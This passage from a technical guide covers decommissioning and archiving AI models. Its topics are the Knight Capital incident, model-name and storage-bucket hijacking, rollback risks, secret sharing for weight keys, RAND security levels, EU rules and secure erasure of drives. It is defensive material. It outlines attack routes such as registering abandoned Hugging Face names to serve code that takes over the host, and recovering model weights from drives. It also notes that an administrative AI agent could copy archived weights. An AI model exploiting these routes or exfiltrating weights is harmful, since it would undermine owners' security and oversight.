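A *route* is a rule that directs requests for an address to a particular server. Once the model is off, the owner should remove the routes to it, including any in test systems, so that a restarted copy receives no requests. But if the owner also gives up a web address, account name or storage name, a stranger may be able to register it and receive whatever people still send there.

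The simplest way to watch for late calls is to keep a small program at the old address that returns an error and records the caller. This program needs neither the weights nor the old system's credentials. The NCSC recommends monitoring after decommissioning because some effects aren't immediately apparent. For a business system, a year of monitoring is a sensible minimum, since it covers the annual accounts and other yearly jobs.

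Each request that arrives after the shutdown needs an explanation. A request at exactly 02:00 every Sunday probably comes from a forgotten scheduled job. Requests that try many different keys suggest an intruder. If a request gets a normal answer instead of an error, a copy of the model is still running somewhere, and the owner should check the inventory again.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

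The best-documented case of retired software running again involved ordinary trading code. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because a program it had stopped using nine years earlier began to run. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

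Knight's order router, SMARS, filled each customer's order by sending one or more smaller orders to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it ran, even once the customer's order was filled.

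In July 2012 Knight added code to SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. To turn the new code on, engineers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once turned on Power Peg. They intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would turn on only the new code. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the work, and no written procedure required a second person to do so.

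When orders for the new programme arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market for shares that customers had already received. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell.

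The company had received a warning. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's first attempts at repair made things worse. While SMARS was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is a normal response to a faulty update, but at Knight that version contained the faulty Power Peg code. Customers' orders still carried the flag that activated it, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

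The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the loss. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. Knight also lacked clear instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders.

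A smaller accident ten months earlier had pointed to the same weakness. In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, left test data in use when trading began on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could fail in similar ways. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

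An AI system can fail in the same way if a team reuses the setting or address that once selected a retired model, because any server the team missed will still load that model. The team should delete the retired model's files and loading code from the servers, and never reuse its flag or name. A second person should then check which version is running on every server and compare the results with the inventory. An error message that mentions a retired component is an early sign of trouble, so someone must receive it as an alert.

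### Names and storage that strangers can claim

Knight's old code belonged to Knight, but if an owner gives up a public name, a stranger can publish something new under it. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this happens on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

A model's full name on Hugging Face combines the name of the account that published it with the name of the model. If the publisher deletes its account, someone else can register the account name and upload a different model under the same full name. Any program that loads the model by name alone will then download the replacement.

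A model's transfer between companies can be harder to notice than its deletion. Suppose one company buys another, moves the acquired models to its own account, and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names to the new ones, so customers' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If a stranger later registers the old account name and uploads models under the old names, the redirection stops and those programs receive the stranger's models without interruption.

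| | The publisher deleted its account | The publisher transferred the model, then deleted its account |
|---|---|---|
| What users experience | The model stops loading | Nothing changes |
| Early sign | A "not found" error (code 404) | A redirect to another account (code 307), and the old account no longer exists |

Saraf and Balassiano tested the weakness on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, both of which let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues included models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each platform, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that gave them access to the machine that ran it. On Microsoft's platform, they obtained the permissions of the service running the model, which an attacker could use to enter a customer's systems. They removed the code after the demonstrations. They also found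 thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim.

Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. That helps customers of one platform, but a publisher can prevent the problem at its source by keeping its account and leaving a notice under the old model's name. People who use a model can specify its exact version with an identifier calculated from its contents, so that a different model under the same name won't load. For an important system, a private, checked copy is safer still, but it must be added to the inventory. Users should also search their code for old model names, including in default settings and examples.

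Cloud storage has a similar weakness. Amazon's S3 service stores files in named containers called buckets, and after an owner deletes a bucket, someone else may be able to register its name. *8 Million Requests Later*, a February 2025 report by the security company watchTowr, describes an exercise costing a little over $400 in which the company's researchers registered about 150 abandoned names. Over two months, government and military networks, banks and large companies sent these buckets more than 8 million requests for files, including software updates and complete virtual machine images.

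Some of the names had been out of use for years. The social network Houseparty stopped operating in 2021, but requests for its software were still arriving from almost 3,000 internet addresses. The software project Emscripten removed one of the buckets from its instructions in March 2015, and requests for its files continued more than nine years later. A few months without use therefore don't make a name safe to release.

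watchTowr could have answered the requests with altered files, but some of the programs would have rejected them. Houseparty's updater, for instance, checked for a digital signature before installing anything. Its users could also download the program directly through a web browser, without that protection. After the research, Amazon took almost all of the names out of circulation, and watchTowr returned a few to their original owners.

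The requests that watchTowr describes were for ordinary software, but companies also keep model weights in this kind of storage. An owner who stops using a bucket should empty it, block public access and log the requests that still arrive. Keeping the empty bucket costs almost nothing and stops anyone else from taking its name. An owner who does give up a bucket should first remove any web addresses and settings that point to it, since a stranger could otherwise publish files that appear to come from the owner's website.

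### Backups and automatic rollbacks

The remaining ways a retired system can come back are inside the organisation. If a server fails, staff may restore last month's backup, which brings back the retired model, its start-up script and the old routes. It may also bring back the supervisor software that the owner removed. Early signs are a restore from a backup that predates the retirement and a server that reports an old version.

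An automatic rollback can also bring back a retired model without anyone's involvement. Many companies install updates with software that checks whether the new version is working and, if not, restores the previous one. If an insurer's new model runs out of memory on a busy morning, the software may reinstall the retired model, and the service will appear to have recovered. This is useful on the first day after a change but dangerous a year later, when the old model may have known faults or outdated information.

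The owner should set a date after which staff may no longer go back to the old version. Until then, staff need that version for the recovery plan. After that date, the owner removes it from the installer's list of available versions, and anyone who wants to run the model again must use the authorised procedure for restarting it from the archive. Restoration plans should also require staff to check a server for retired systems before reconnecting it to the network.

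A stronger safeguard is to make the servers refuse retired versions. The owner calculates a hash of each approved model file and puts the hashes on a numbered list. It then signs the list with a private key, and servers use the matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered it. Before loading a model, a server checks that:

- the signature on the list is valid
- the list's number is at least as high as the highest the server has seen
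- the hash of the model file is on the list.

Signing only the model files would not be enough, because the owner signed the retired model when it was in service and that signature remains valid. The second check prevents a similar problem with the list, since a backup from last year may contain a properly signed list that still includes the retired model. The owner must store the highest number somewhere that restoring a backup can't overwrite, such as a separate service.

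A list of approved versions works better than a list of forbidden ones, because a compressed copy of a retired model has a different hash and would not match the forbidden list. Neither list stops someone from running a stolen copy on a machine that doesn't check it.

| How a retired system returns | Early sign | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Old code remains and a new system reuses its flag | Errors that mention the retired component | Delete the old code, and never reuse its flag |
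| Someone misses a server | One server reports a different version | A second person checks every server |
| A stranger registers a model's old name | A "not found" error or an unexpected redirect | Keep the account, and have users specify exact versions |
| A stranger registers an old storage name | Requests for missing files | Keep the empty storage, and require signed files |
| Staff restore a backup | A retired version appears after a repair | Servers refuse versions that aren't on the current list |
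| Installation software rolls back an update | The version number goes down | Remove retired versions from the installer |

### What remains in the organisation

A retired model can still affect decisions even if every copy stays off. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, June 2026) uses the term in its title for the lasting effects of a withdrawn system on the organisation that used it and the people that organisation deals with. The paper divides these effects into six kinds and gives a question for identifying each. The examples here are for the lender whose credit-scoring model marked down applicants from certain districts.

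| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | Old risk scores remain in customers' files |
| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without it? | New staff have never assessed an application themselves |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? | Managers ask for extra documents from applicants in the same districts |
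| Equity | Are particular people still bearing unresolved harm? | Rejected applicants have had to borrow at higher rates |
| Accountability | Can the organisation name who is responsible for repairs? | The model's former manager has left |
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders distrust the organisation, even if it did not harm them? | People from those districts no longer apply |

Scores left in records are the most direct way for an old model to influence a new one. If the lender trains the replacement on past decisions, the replacement may learn the old model's bias. Deleting the scores could destroy evidence, so the lender should label each one with the model version that produced it, hide the scores from staff who make new decisions, and exclude them from training data. It should also examine past approvals and refusals, because the old scores influenced them.

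Lost skills are easier to measure before the system is shut down. A day-long trial outage shows whether staff can still do the work, and the owner can delay the shutdown if staff need training. Altered routines are harder to see because people may not remember where they came from. Comparing current written procedures with those from before the model was introduced will reveal some of them. To find the rest, a manager has to watch people work and ask why they do each step.

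Frimpong also proposes a decommissioning protocol with thirteen steps, each with evidence that an auditor could ask for. The organisation first records why it is withdrawing the system, and then preserves its outputs, decision logs and data. It compares the system's intended use with its actual use, reviews incidents and near misses, and looks for the lasting effects listed in the table. In later steps, the organisation keeps a way open for people to challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, carries out repairs and tells the public. Finally, it updates purchasing and audit rules with what it has learned.

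Much of this has to start before the shutdown, because afterwards it may be too late to preserve a decision log that existed only on the model's server or to observe how staff used the scores. The protocol gives little coverage to technical matters such as credentials and restarts, so an owner would also need a shutdown plan.

The strongest evidence for the protocol comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately selected families with a migration background. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The authority often made them repay tens of thousands of euros, and many fell into debt. Frimpong cites Amnesty International's finding that,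 in more than 1,600 instances, youth-protection services took children from their homes because of the families' financial and administrative troubles.

Ending the use of the algorithm repaired none of the harm. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The case is good evidence that an organisation must keep records, complaints procedures and responsible staff after it withdraws a system. It is weaker evidence that an algorithm's routines continue after its withdrawal, because most of the harm began while the system was in use. Frimpong also doesn't separate the algorithm's contribution from that of the officials who pursued the families.

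Frimpong's other example, Amazon's experimental hiring tool, rests on inference. Amazon developed the tool between 2014 and 2017 from a decade of hiring decisions, and the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Recruiters looked at its recommendations but didn't rely on them alone. Nobody has published a verified account of how the tool affected Amazon's hiring after the company withdrew it. Frimpong acknowledges this and uses the case only to show that such effects are plausible.

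Companies have little reason to adopt the protocol voluntarily, because it requires them to document their own failures and name who is responsible for dealing with them. Frimpong thinks it would work mainly as a condition of contracts or licences, with some legal protection for honest reporting, as aviation already has. A hospital or government agency buying an AI system could already require the supplier to hand over decision logs and help with complaints for a fixed period after the system is retired. It should agree those terms before the system enters service, while the supplier still wants the contract.

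## Keeping archived weights secure

An owner that archives a model for research or later investigations needs to be able to run it again with permission, and nobody else should be able to run it. These aims conflict because extra copies and key holders protect against loss but give a thief more targets. Unlike a live service, an archive has no customers waiting for answers, so the owner can keep it offline and make access slow.

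### Copies, hashes and software

Suppose each stored copy has a 5% chance of becoming unreadable over the storage period and a 1% chance of being stolen. With *n* copies, the chance of losing them all is 0.05ⁿ, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3% |
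| 10 | Practically zero | 10% |

A second copy of the weights in another building removes most of the risk of loss. Unless the owner encrypts them, further copies mainly make theft easier. A drive encrypted with a 256-bit key is useless to someone without the key, so an owner that stores the key elsewhere can keep a third copy with little added risk of theft.

Staff should keep the drives disconnected from any computer except when checking or using them. This prevents attacks over a network and accidental restarts, but someone can still carry a drive away, and nobody notices a fault on a disconnected drive until they try to read it. Staff should therefore check each file against its hash every year. The owner needs two hashes per file. A hash of the encrypted file lets staff check the drive without the key, and a hash of the unencrypted weights confirms at a restart that the right model was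 restored. The owner should keep both on a signed list in a different place, because anyone who can replace a file can also replace a hash stored beside it.

The weights may not run as before without the software and settings around them. The archive therefore needs everything that an escrow deposit would contain, including test inputs with the outputs the model gave while it was in service. Easily forgotten items include:

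- the exact versions of the libraries that the software uses
- the tokeniser, which converts text into the numbers that a language model takes as input
- settings such as how randomly the model chooses words
- a description of the hardware
- the rules for a restart.

Even a model restored from a complete archive may give slightly different answers on newer hardware, because computers round as they add. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A different chip may add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny difference that results can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, which then changes the rest of the answer. The owner should decide before shutdown how close the test outputs must be to count as a match.

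Suitable hardware may also be hard to find. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, take up about 1.56 TB in 96 files, and that running it with a common program for such models requires at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips.

### Splitting the key

If one person holds the key, that person can lose or misuse it. *Secret sharing* splits a key into pieces, called shares, so that a set number of holders can rebuild it together and a smaller group learns nothing about it. A common choice is to require any three of five holders.

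The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. The owner chooses a prime number larger than the key and two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates

*f*(*x*) = key + *ax* + *bx*²

keeping only the remainder after dividing by the prime. The first holder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out *f*(0), which is the key.

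For example, let the key be 11, the prime 17, *a* = 7 and *b* = 4. The five shares are 5, 7, 0, 1 and 10. The first three holders can recover the key with the formula

key = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 15 − 21 + 0 = −6

and −6 is equivalent to 11, because −6 + 17 = 11. If only the first two meet, they know that the key is −6 + *f*(3), but *f*(3) could be anything from 0 to 16. Every possible key is still equally likely. The same is true of a real key, with a much larger prime.

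The owner loses the key if at least three of the five shares disappear. If each disappears independently with probability *p*, the chance of that is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three shares from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. At *p* = 5%, the owner has about a 0.12% chance of losing the key. The same formula gives the chance that a thief collects enough shares to expose the key, which is about 0.008% if the thief has a 2% chance of stealing each one. With a single holder and the same risks, the key would have a 5% chance of being lost and a 2% chance of being stolen.

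These figures hold only if shares are lost or stolen independently, and often they aren't. Five employees may keep their shares in the same password manager, lose their jobs on the same day, or all obey the same forged message from the chief executive. If there is a 1% chance of one event that destroys every share, the risk of losing the key rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A 0.5% chance of one breach that exposes every share raises the risk of theft more than sixtyfold. Holders should therefore work for different organisations, use different kinds of storage and live in different places.

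The risk of losing the key grows the longer the shares go unchecked. Suppose the 5% risk is per year and nobody checks the shares for ten years. Each share then has a 40% chance of being lost, and the chance of losing the key is about 32%. If the owner checks every year and replaces missing shares, the ten-year risk is only about 1.2%. The simplest way to replace them is to draw a new curve for the same key and give everyone a new share. Old shares don't work with new ones, so a thief who steals one share this year and two the next cannot combine them. Three old shares would still reveal the key, so the holders must destroy them.

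### RAND's security levels

How much protection an archive needs depends on who might try to steal from it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop, based partly on interviews with about thirty experts. The table lists some of the storage measures for each level. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures for stored weights |
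|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, and a log of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Storage only on servers, 256-bit encryption, and searches for untracked copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations, and machines used for nothing else |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, with hardware that limits how much data can leave |
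| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and no way to recover a lost key |

The security levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Much of the difficulty of reaching the upper security levels comes from serving users. A live model has to send out answers, and an attacker can try to smuggle the weights out among them. RAND therefore limits the data that may leave an isolated SL5 network to 50 GB a month. A trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter takes up 500 GB, so an attacker could smuggle it out in ten months at that rate. The owner of an archive has no public interface to defend and can set the limit to zero between restarts.

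An offline archive can therefore meet SL5's isolation requirement with ordinary equipment, but SL5 also requires armed guards, carefully vetted suppliers and eight independent layers of defence. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is the first version of a standard for reaching it.

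Developers' live systems have been well below that. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading labs were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If that was right, moving weights from such a system to an offline archive would have made them considerably more secure, unless someone had already stolen them or a less secure copy remained elsewhere.

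RAND bans the recovery of lost keys, so an owner that has promised to preserve a model could break that promise by losing a key. Secret sharing is a reasonable solution because the owner can lose two shares and still rebuild the key, without creating a second way to access it. A strict assessor might still consider the spare shares a recovery system, so the owner should explain the arrangement in its security plan.

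RAND later extended its framework to algorithmic insights, such as training methods, which are harder to protect than weights because they can leak through code, documents and conversation. Staff don't need the training methods to run an old model, so the owner should store documents that describe them separately from the weights or leave them out of the archive.

### Authorising a restart

Restarting an archived model creates a working copy of a model that the owner had secured, so each restart needs its own approval. The request should name the exact version, the purpose of the restart, the people who will use the copy, the machine it will run on, what information may leave that machine, and the date the copy must be deleted. RAND's SL3 measures require several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each full copy of the weights.

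At least one approver should have no stake in the result. The lender's regional manager, for example, should not be able to approve a request to restore the old credit-scoring model, or choose who does. A waiting period of a few days gives others time to object. It also makes it harder for an intruder with several stolen accounts to ask for a restart and approve it overnight.

The conditions should depend on the purpose. The time limits here are suggestions:

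| Purpose | Who approves | Where the model runs | When the copy must go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating a past decision | Heads of legal affairs and security | One offline machine | When the investigators accept the results, or after 30 days |
| Research | Heads of research and security | An isolated network | On the study's end date, within six months |
| Return to service | A board member, and everyone who would approve a new model | Live servers, after new tests | On a new retirement date |

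RAND describes two suitable environments for research. In one, researchers work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. In the other, they can run any program on the weights, but the server releases very little data. RAND gives the example of 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, the server would release about 3.5 GB a year, less than 1% of the 500 GB version of the trillion-parameter model.

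At SL3, RAND also suggests allowing at most 100 people to access the restricted server, 50 to access the isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of its experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the total number of people with access was in the low tens. An archive that staff open once or twice a year needs far fewer people with access. Its owner should also keep AI agents that do administrative work out of the storage accounts, since an agent with an administrator's permissions could copy the files as easily as a dishonest employee could.

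Extending the end date should require a new approval. When the work ends, staff stop the model, erase the temporary copy and any data the machine saved, and confirm that only the archived copies remain. Whoever rebuilt the key may have kept it, so the owner should encrypt the archive with a new key, issue new shares, and erase the files that the old key can open. Holders can practise the whole procedure on a dummy file to find missing shares without exposing the real weights.

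### How long the EU Code requires protection

In the EU, developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on weights.

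The *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to keep protecting a model until its weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". This duty continues after the model is retired, although the separate duty to monitor it on the market ends. If someone steals weights from an archive, the signatory must report the theft to the EU's AI Office within five days of finding out. The Code's glossary doesn't define "securely deleted", so a signatory that wants to stop protecting a model should be able to explain how it erased the weights.

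Each signatory decides which attackers to defend against, but these must include insiders and skilled criminals. The Code describes the latter as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. These are much the same attackers that RAND's SL3 should stop. For weights that the developer has not released, the security measures include:

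- a secure register of every device and location that holds them
- alerts if someone copies them to a device that the company doesn't manage
- 256-bit encryption, with the key on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module
- decryption only into memory that clears when the power goes off
- a review at least every six months of who has access.

The security chip requirement is awkward for an archive because the chip is tied to one computer and may fail with it. Signatories may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective and they justify it, so splitting the key among several holders should be acceptable.

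The Code also exempts signatories from applying these measures to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Because downloadable models keep improving, most archived models should eventually be exempt.

### How soon public models catch up

In December 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by finding when a closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a summary in Japanese, gives the results. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached its score 93 days earlier. Most of the major open-weight models were two to six months behind at release.

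Other estimates vary with the ability and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months in general ability in May 2026, but six to seven months in hacking that October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the gap in hacking at four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

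A rough estimate of how long an archived model will need protection under the Code is:

remaining time ≈ gap − age at retirement

The median model in Ku and Siddiqui's study lasted about 16 months, so a typical model would already qualify for the exemption when it retires, even if the gap is ten months. A leading model withdrawn after two months would need protection for another one to five months if the gap is three to seven months, or for up to eight if the private tests are right. It may need protection for longer, because the exemption requires a public model that is better, and these estimates measure when a public model matches it.

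A retired model may still need protection after public models surpass its average performance, because it may remain better in one dangerous area. Suppose a retired model scores 60 in programming, 60 in mathematics and 90 in virology, an average of 70. A public model scores 80, 80 and 65, an average of 75. Someone planning to make a biological weapon would still have good reason to steal the retired model because of its higher virology score.

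The Code doesn't say whether an "inferior" model must be weaker in every respect, but comparisons are between single versions, so an owner can't combine one public model that is better at virology with another that is better at hacking. The owner also has to compare the version actually in the archive, which may be a checkpoint from before safety training.

On a cautious reading, a model qualifies only when a single public model exceeds it in every ability that made it dangerous. The owner should test the two side by side and keep the results with the archive. An older model may soon meet this standard for hacking. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Stealing a weaker closed model would give a thief less hacking ability than downloading GLM-5.3.

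The exemption covers only the Code's security measures, so the owner still has to protect weights that contain personal data.

### When the company is sold or fails

If a company holding archived weights is sold whole, its contracts and promises normally continue, but a buyer of selected assets can take the weights without the promises unless the sale contract includes them. A buyer that hasn't signed the EU Code isn't bound by it. The seller should therefore write the restart rules and any end date into the sale contract, and erase its own copies once the buyer has confirmed that the buyer's copies work.

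Insolvency puts archived weights at greater risk because the people who looked after them may leave within days, while the administrator looks for assets to sell. If nobody pays the bills, a cloud provider may close the account that holds the encryption keys. Drives containing the weights can end up in an auction of office equipment.

Secret sharing can keep an archive usable after its owner has gone. Suppose any three of five shares can open the archive, and the company holds two, while a law firm, an escrow company and a university hold one each. If the company's shares disappear, all three outside shares are needed. With a 5% chance of losing each one, the probability that all three survive is only 86%. A fourth outside share raises the chance that at least three survive to almost 99%, but it also roughly doubles the chance that a thief collects three shares, to 0.015%. The outside holders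 could open the archive without the owner's consent, so someone else should store the encrypted files.

The owner and the holders should agree in advance what each event will trigger:

| Event | Agreed action |
|---|---|
| Sale of the company | The new owner names a person in charge and replaces any holders who leave |
| Sale of the model alone | The buyer accepts the restrictions, and the seller erases its copies |
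| Insolvency | A named successor takes over the archive, or the holders destroy their shares |
| A missed yearly check | The outside holders contact the owner, and follow the insolvency plan if nobody answers within 60 days |

The company should sign this agreement while it is financially healthy. In many countries, courts can reverse a transfer that a company made for too little money shortly before it failed, and creditors may object if the company destroys something they could have sold. The successor needs money for storage and checks, and the company can provide it in advance. If a model has dangerous abilities that no public model has matched, destroying the shares is the safer default, because an administrator cannot be expected to judge whether a buyer would misuse the model.

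## Erasing the weights

After choosing which copies to destroy, the owner has to make sure nobody can recover them. The right method depends on the kind of storage, who controls it and who might try to recover the data.

### Why a deleted file can still be read

A storage system keeps a file's contents separately from its index entry, which records the file's name and location. Deleting the file removes the entry and marks the space as free. The contents stay there until the system happens to write something else over them. This is why a computer can delete an 800 GB file in a moment, even though writing it took several minutes.

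Recovery software searches the disk directly, without using the index. Model files are fairly easy to find this way, because common formats begin with a readable list of the model's layers. Recovery is even easier with some cloud storage, which keeps old versions of each file and records a deletion as one more version. An administrator can undo that deletion with a single command.

### Clear, purge and destroy

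The usual reference for doing better is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, known as SP 800-88. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) wrote its second revision, which NIST published on 26 September 2025 to replace the 2014 version. It describes three methods:

| Method | What it does | Whom it stops | The drive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Writes new data over every location a user can reach, or resets the device | Someone reading the drive through its normal connection | Usable |
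| Purge | Erases all the storage areas with a built-in command, or destroys the encryption key | A laboratory with the most advanced equipment | Usually usable |
| Destroy | Melts, burns or disintegrates the drive | The same laboratory | Unusable |

The choice between clearing, purging and destroying a drive depends on how sensitive the data is and where the drive is going. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure software company Blancco, quotes the revision's advice to prefer purging to clearing whenever possible. Purging is suitable for a drive that stays inside the organisation, even if it held highly sensitive data. A drive that held highly sensitive data should be destroyed if it is leaving the organisation.

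For model weights, this means a developer can purge the drives that held a leading model and reuse them for its next model, but should not sell them. The hospital could purge and sell the drives that held its triage classifier only if it rated the patient data in the weights as no more than moderately sensitive, which would be hard to justify. Clearing is enough for an open-weight model, because anyone can already download it.

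Organisations used to overwrite hard disks many times with different patterns, in extreme cases more than thirty times, but NIST now advises against this and recommends purging or destroying a drive if one overwrite isn't enough. Shredding is now suitable only for the least sensitive data, because storage has become so dense. A flash chip smaller than a postage stamp can hold a terabyte, and a shredder that makes stamp-sized pieces may leave one intact.

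*Degaussing*, which scrambles the data on a magnetic disk with a strong magnetic field, is also less useful than it was. Newer disks need stronger fields than many existing machines produce, and the revision no longer counts degaussing as a way to destroy a drive. It is less clear whether degaussing still counts as purging. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) lists how to classify it among the field's open questions.

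### Why overwriting misses data on flash drives

Most fast storage for AI now uses flash memory, which can't overwrite data in place. A flash chip stores data in pages and groups the pages into blocks. Writing to a page can only change ones to zeros. To get the ones back, the drive has to erase a whole block, which may contain data from other files.

When a program overwrites part of a file, a solid-state drive writes the new version to an empty page, updates its internal map and leaves the old version in place. The drive also spreads writes across the chips so that no block wears out early, a practice called *wear levelling*. To make both easier, manufacturers include spare cells that the computer can't address. A drive with 1,024 GB of memory might have only 900 GB available to the user. Old data can remain in the other 124 GB, where no ordinary write command can reach it.

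In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how much data survives erasure. They filled drives with recognisable patterns, tried to erase the data, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Their reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost $200.

Erasing single files worked worst. All 13 published overwriting procedures tested left data behind. Between 4% and 75% of a file's contents remained on the internal drives. Overwriting all the free space 100 times still left at least 79% of the deleted data on the one internal drive tested this way.

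Overwriting a whole drive was more successful. Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still contained about 1 GB of old data after twenty. Degaussing had no effect on the seven flash chips tested, because flash doesn't store data magnetically.

Eight of twelve drives had a built-in erase command, and four of those carried it out correctly. These commands should have been the most reliable method, since the manufacturer knows where the drive stores all its data. One drive reported success but had erased nothing. Two others had a fault that usually stopped the command from working, though they did report the failure. The eighth encrypted its data, so nobody could tell whether the command had worked.

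A leftover 4% of a model sounds harmless, because a model with most of its weights missing doesn't work. But a popular model may be on many drives. Suppose each of the 120 inference servers in the earlier example keeps a random 4% of the weights after staff overwrite the file. The chance that any given piece survives on at least one server is:

1 − 0.96¹²⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A thief who bought all the drives could rebuild nearly the whole model. The pieces left on real drives aren't random, so they would probably overlap more and the thief would recover less, but the owner can't count on that.

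### What has changed since 2011

Those twelve drives are long obsolete, and their failure rates are a poor guide to drives on sale today. Flash still works the same way, though, so overwriting remains the wrong method for it. The main improvement is in the erase commands. In 2011, a command to erase every block that held user data, including blocks a user can't reach, was still in draft, and none of the drives supported it.

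IEEE 2883, published in 2022 by the engineering standards body IEEE, specifies erasure techniques for each type of storage and connection, according to the storage industry association SNIA (2022). Chandramouli and colleagues note that NVMe, the main specification for fast flash drives, now refers to IEEE 2883 for its purge requirements. In its revision, NIST dropped its own device-by-device instructions, apart from those on encryption, and now tells organisations to follow IEEE 2883, the US National Security Agency's specifications or another standard they have approved.

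An owner still has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command correctly. For drives that will hold valuable weights, it is worth buying models that conform to IEEE 2883 and having a laboratory take apart one erased drive of each type. Any drive that reports an error is destroyed.

Erasing a single file remains difficult. Built-in erase commands normally act on the whole drive, and the Chandramouli and Hibbard draft of July 2025 warns that sensitive data may have spilled into areas outside the part being erased. If a drive holds both a retired model and files the owner still needs, the safest course is to move those files and purge the whole drive.

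### Destroying the key instead of the data

*Cryptographic erase* avoids most of these problems. If the weights were encrypted from the start, the owner can destroy the key and leave the encrypted file in place, because without the key the file looks like random numbers.

Storage systems normally use keys in layers. The *data key* encrypts the weights. A second key, the *wrapping key*, encrypts the data key, so that the system can store the data key safely beside the file. A password or a security chip may protect the wrapping key in turn. Writing *E* for encryption, the storage contains:

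*C* = *E*(data key, weights)

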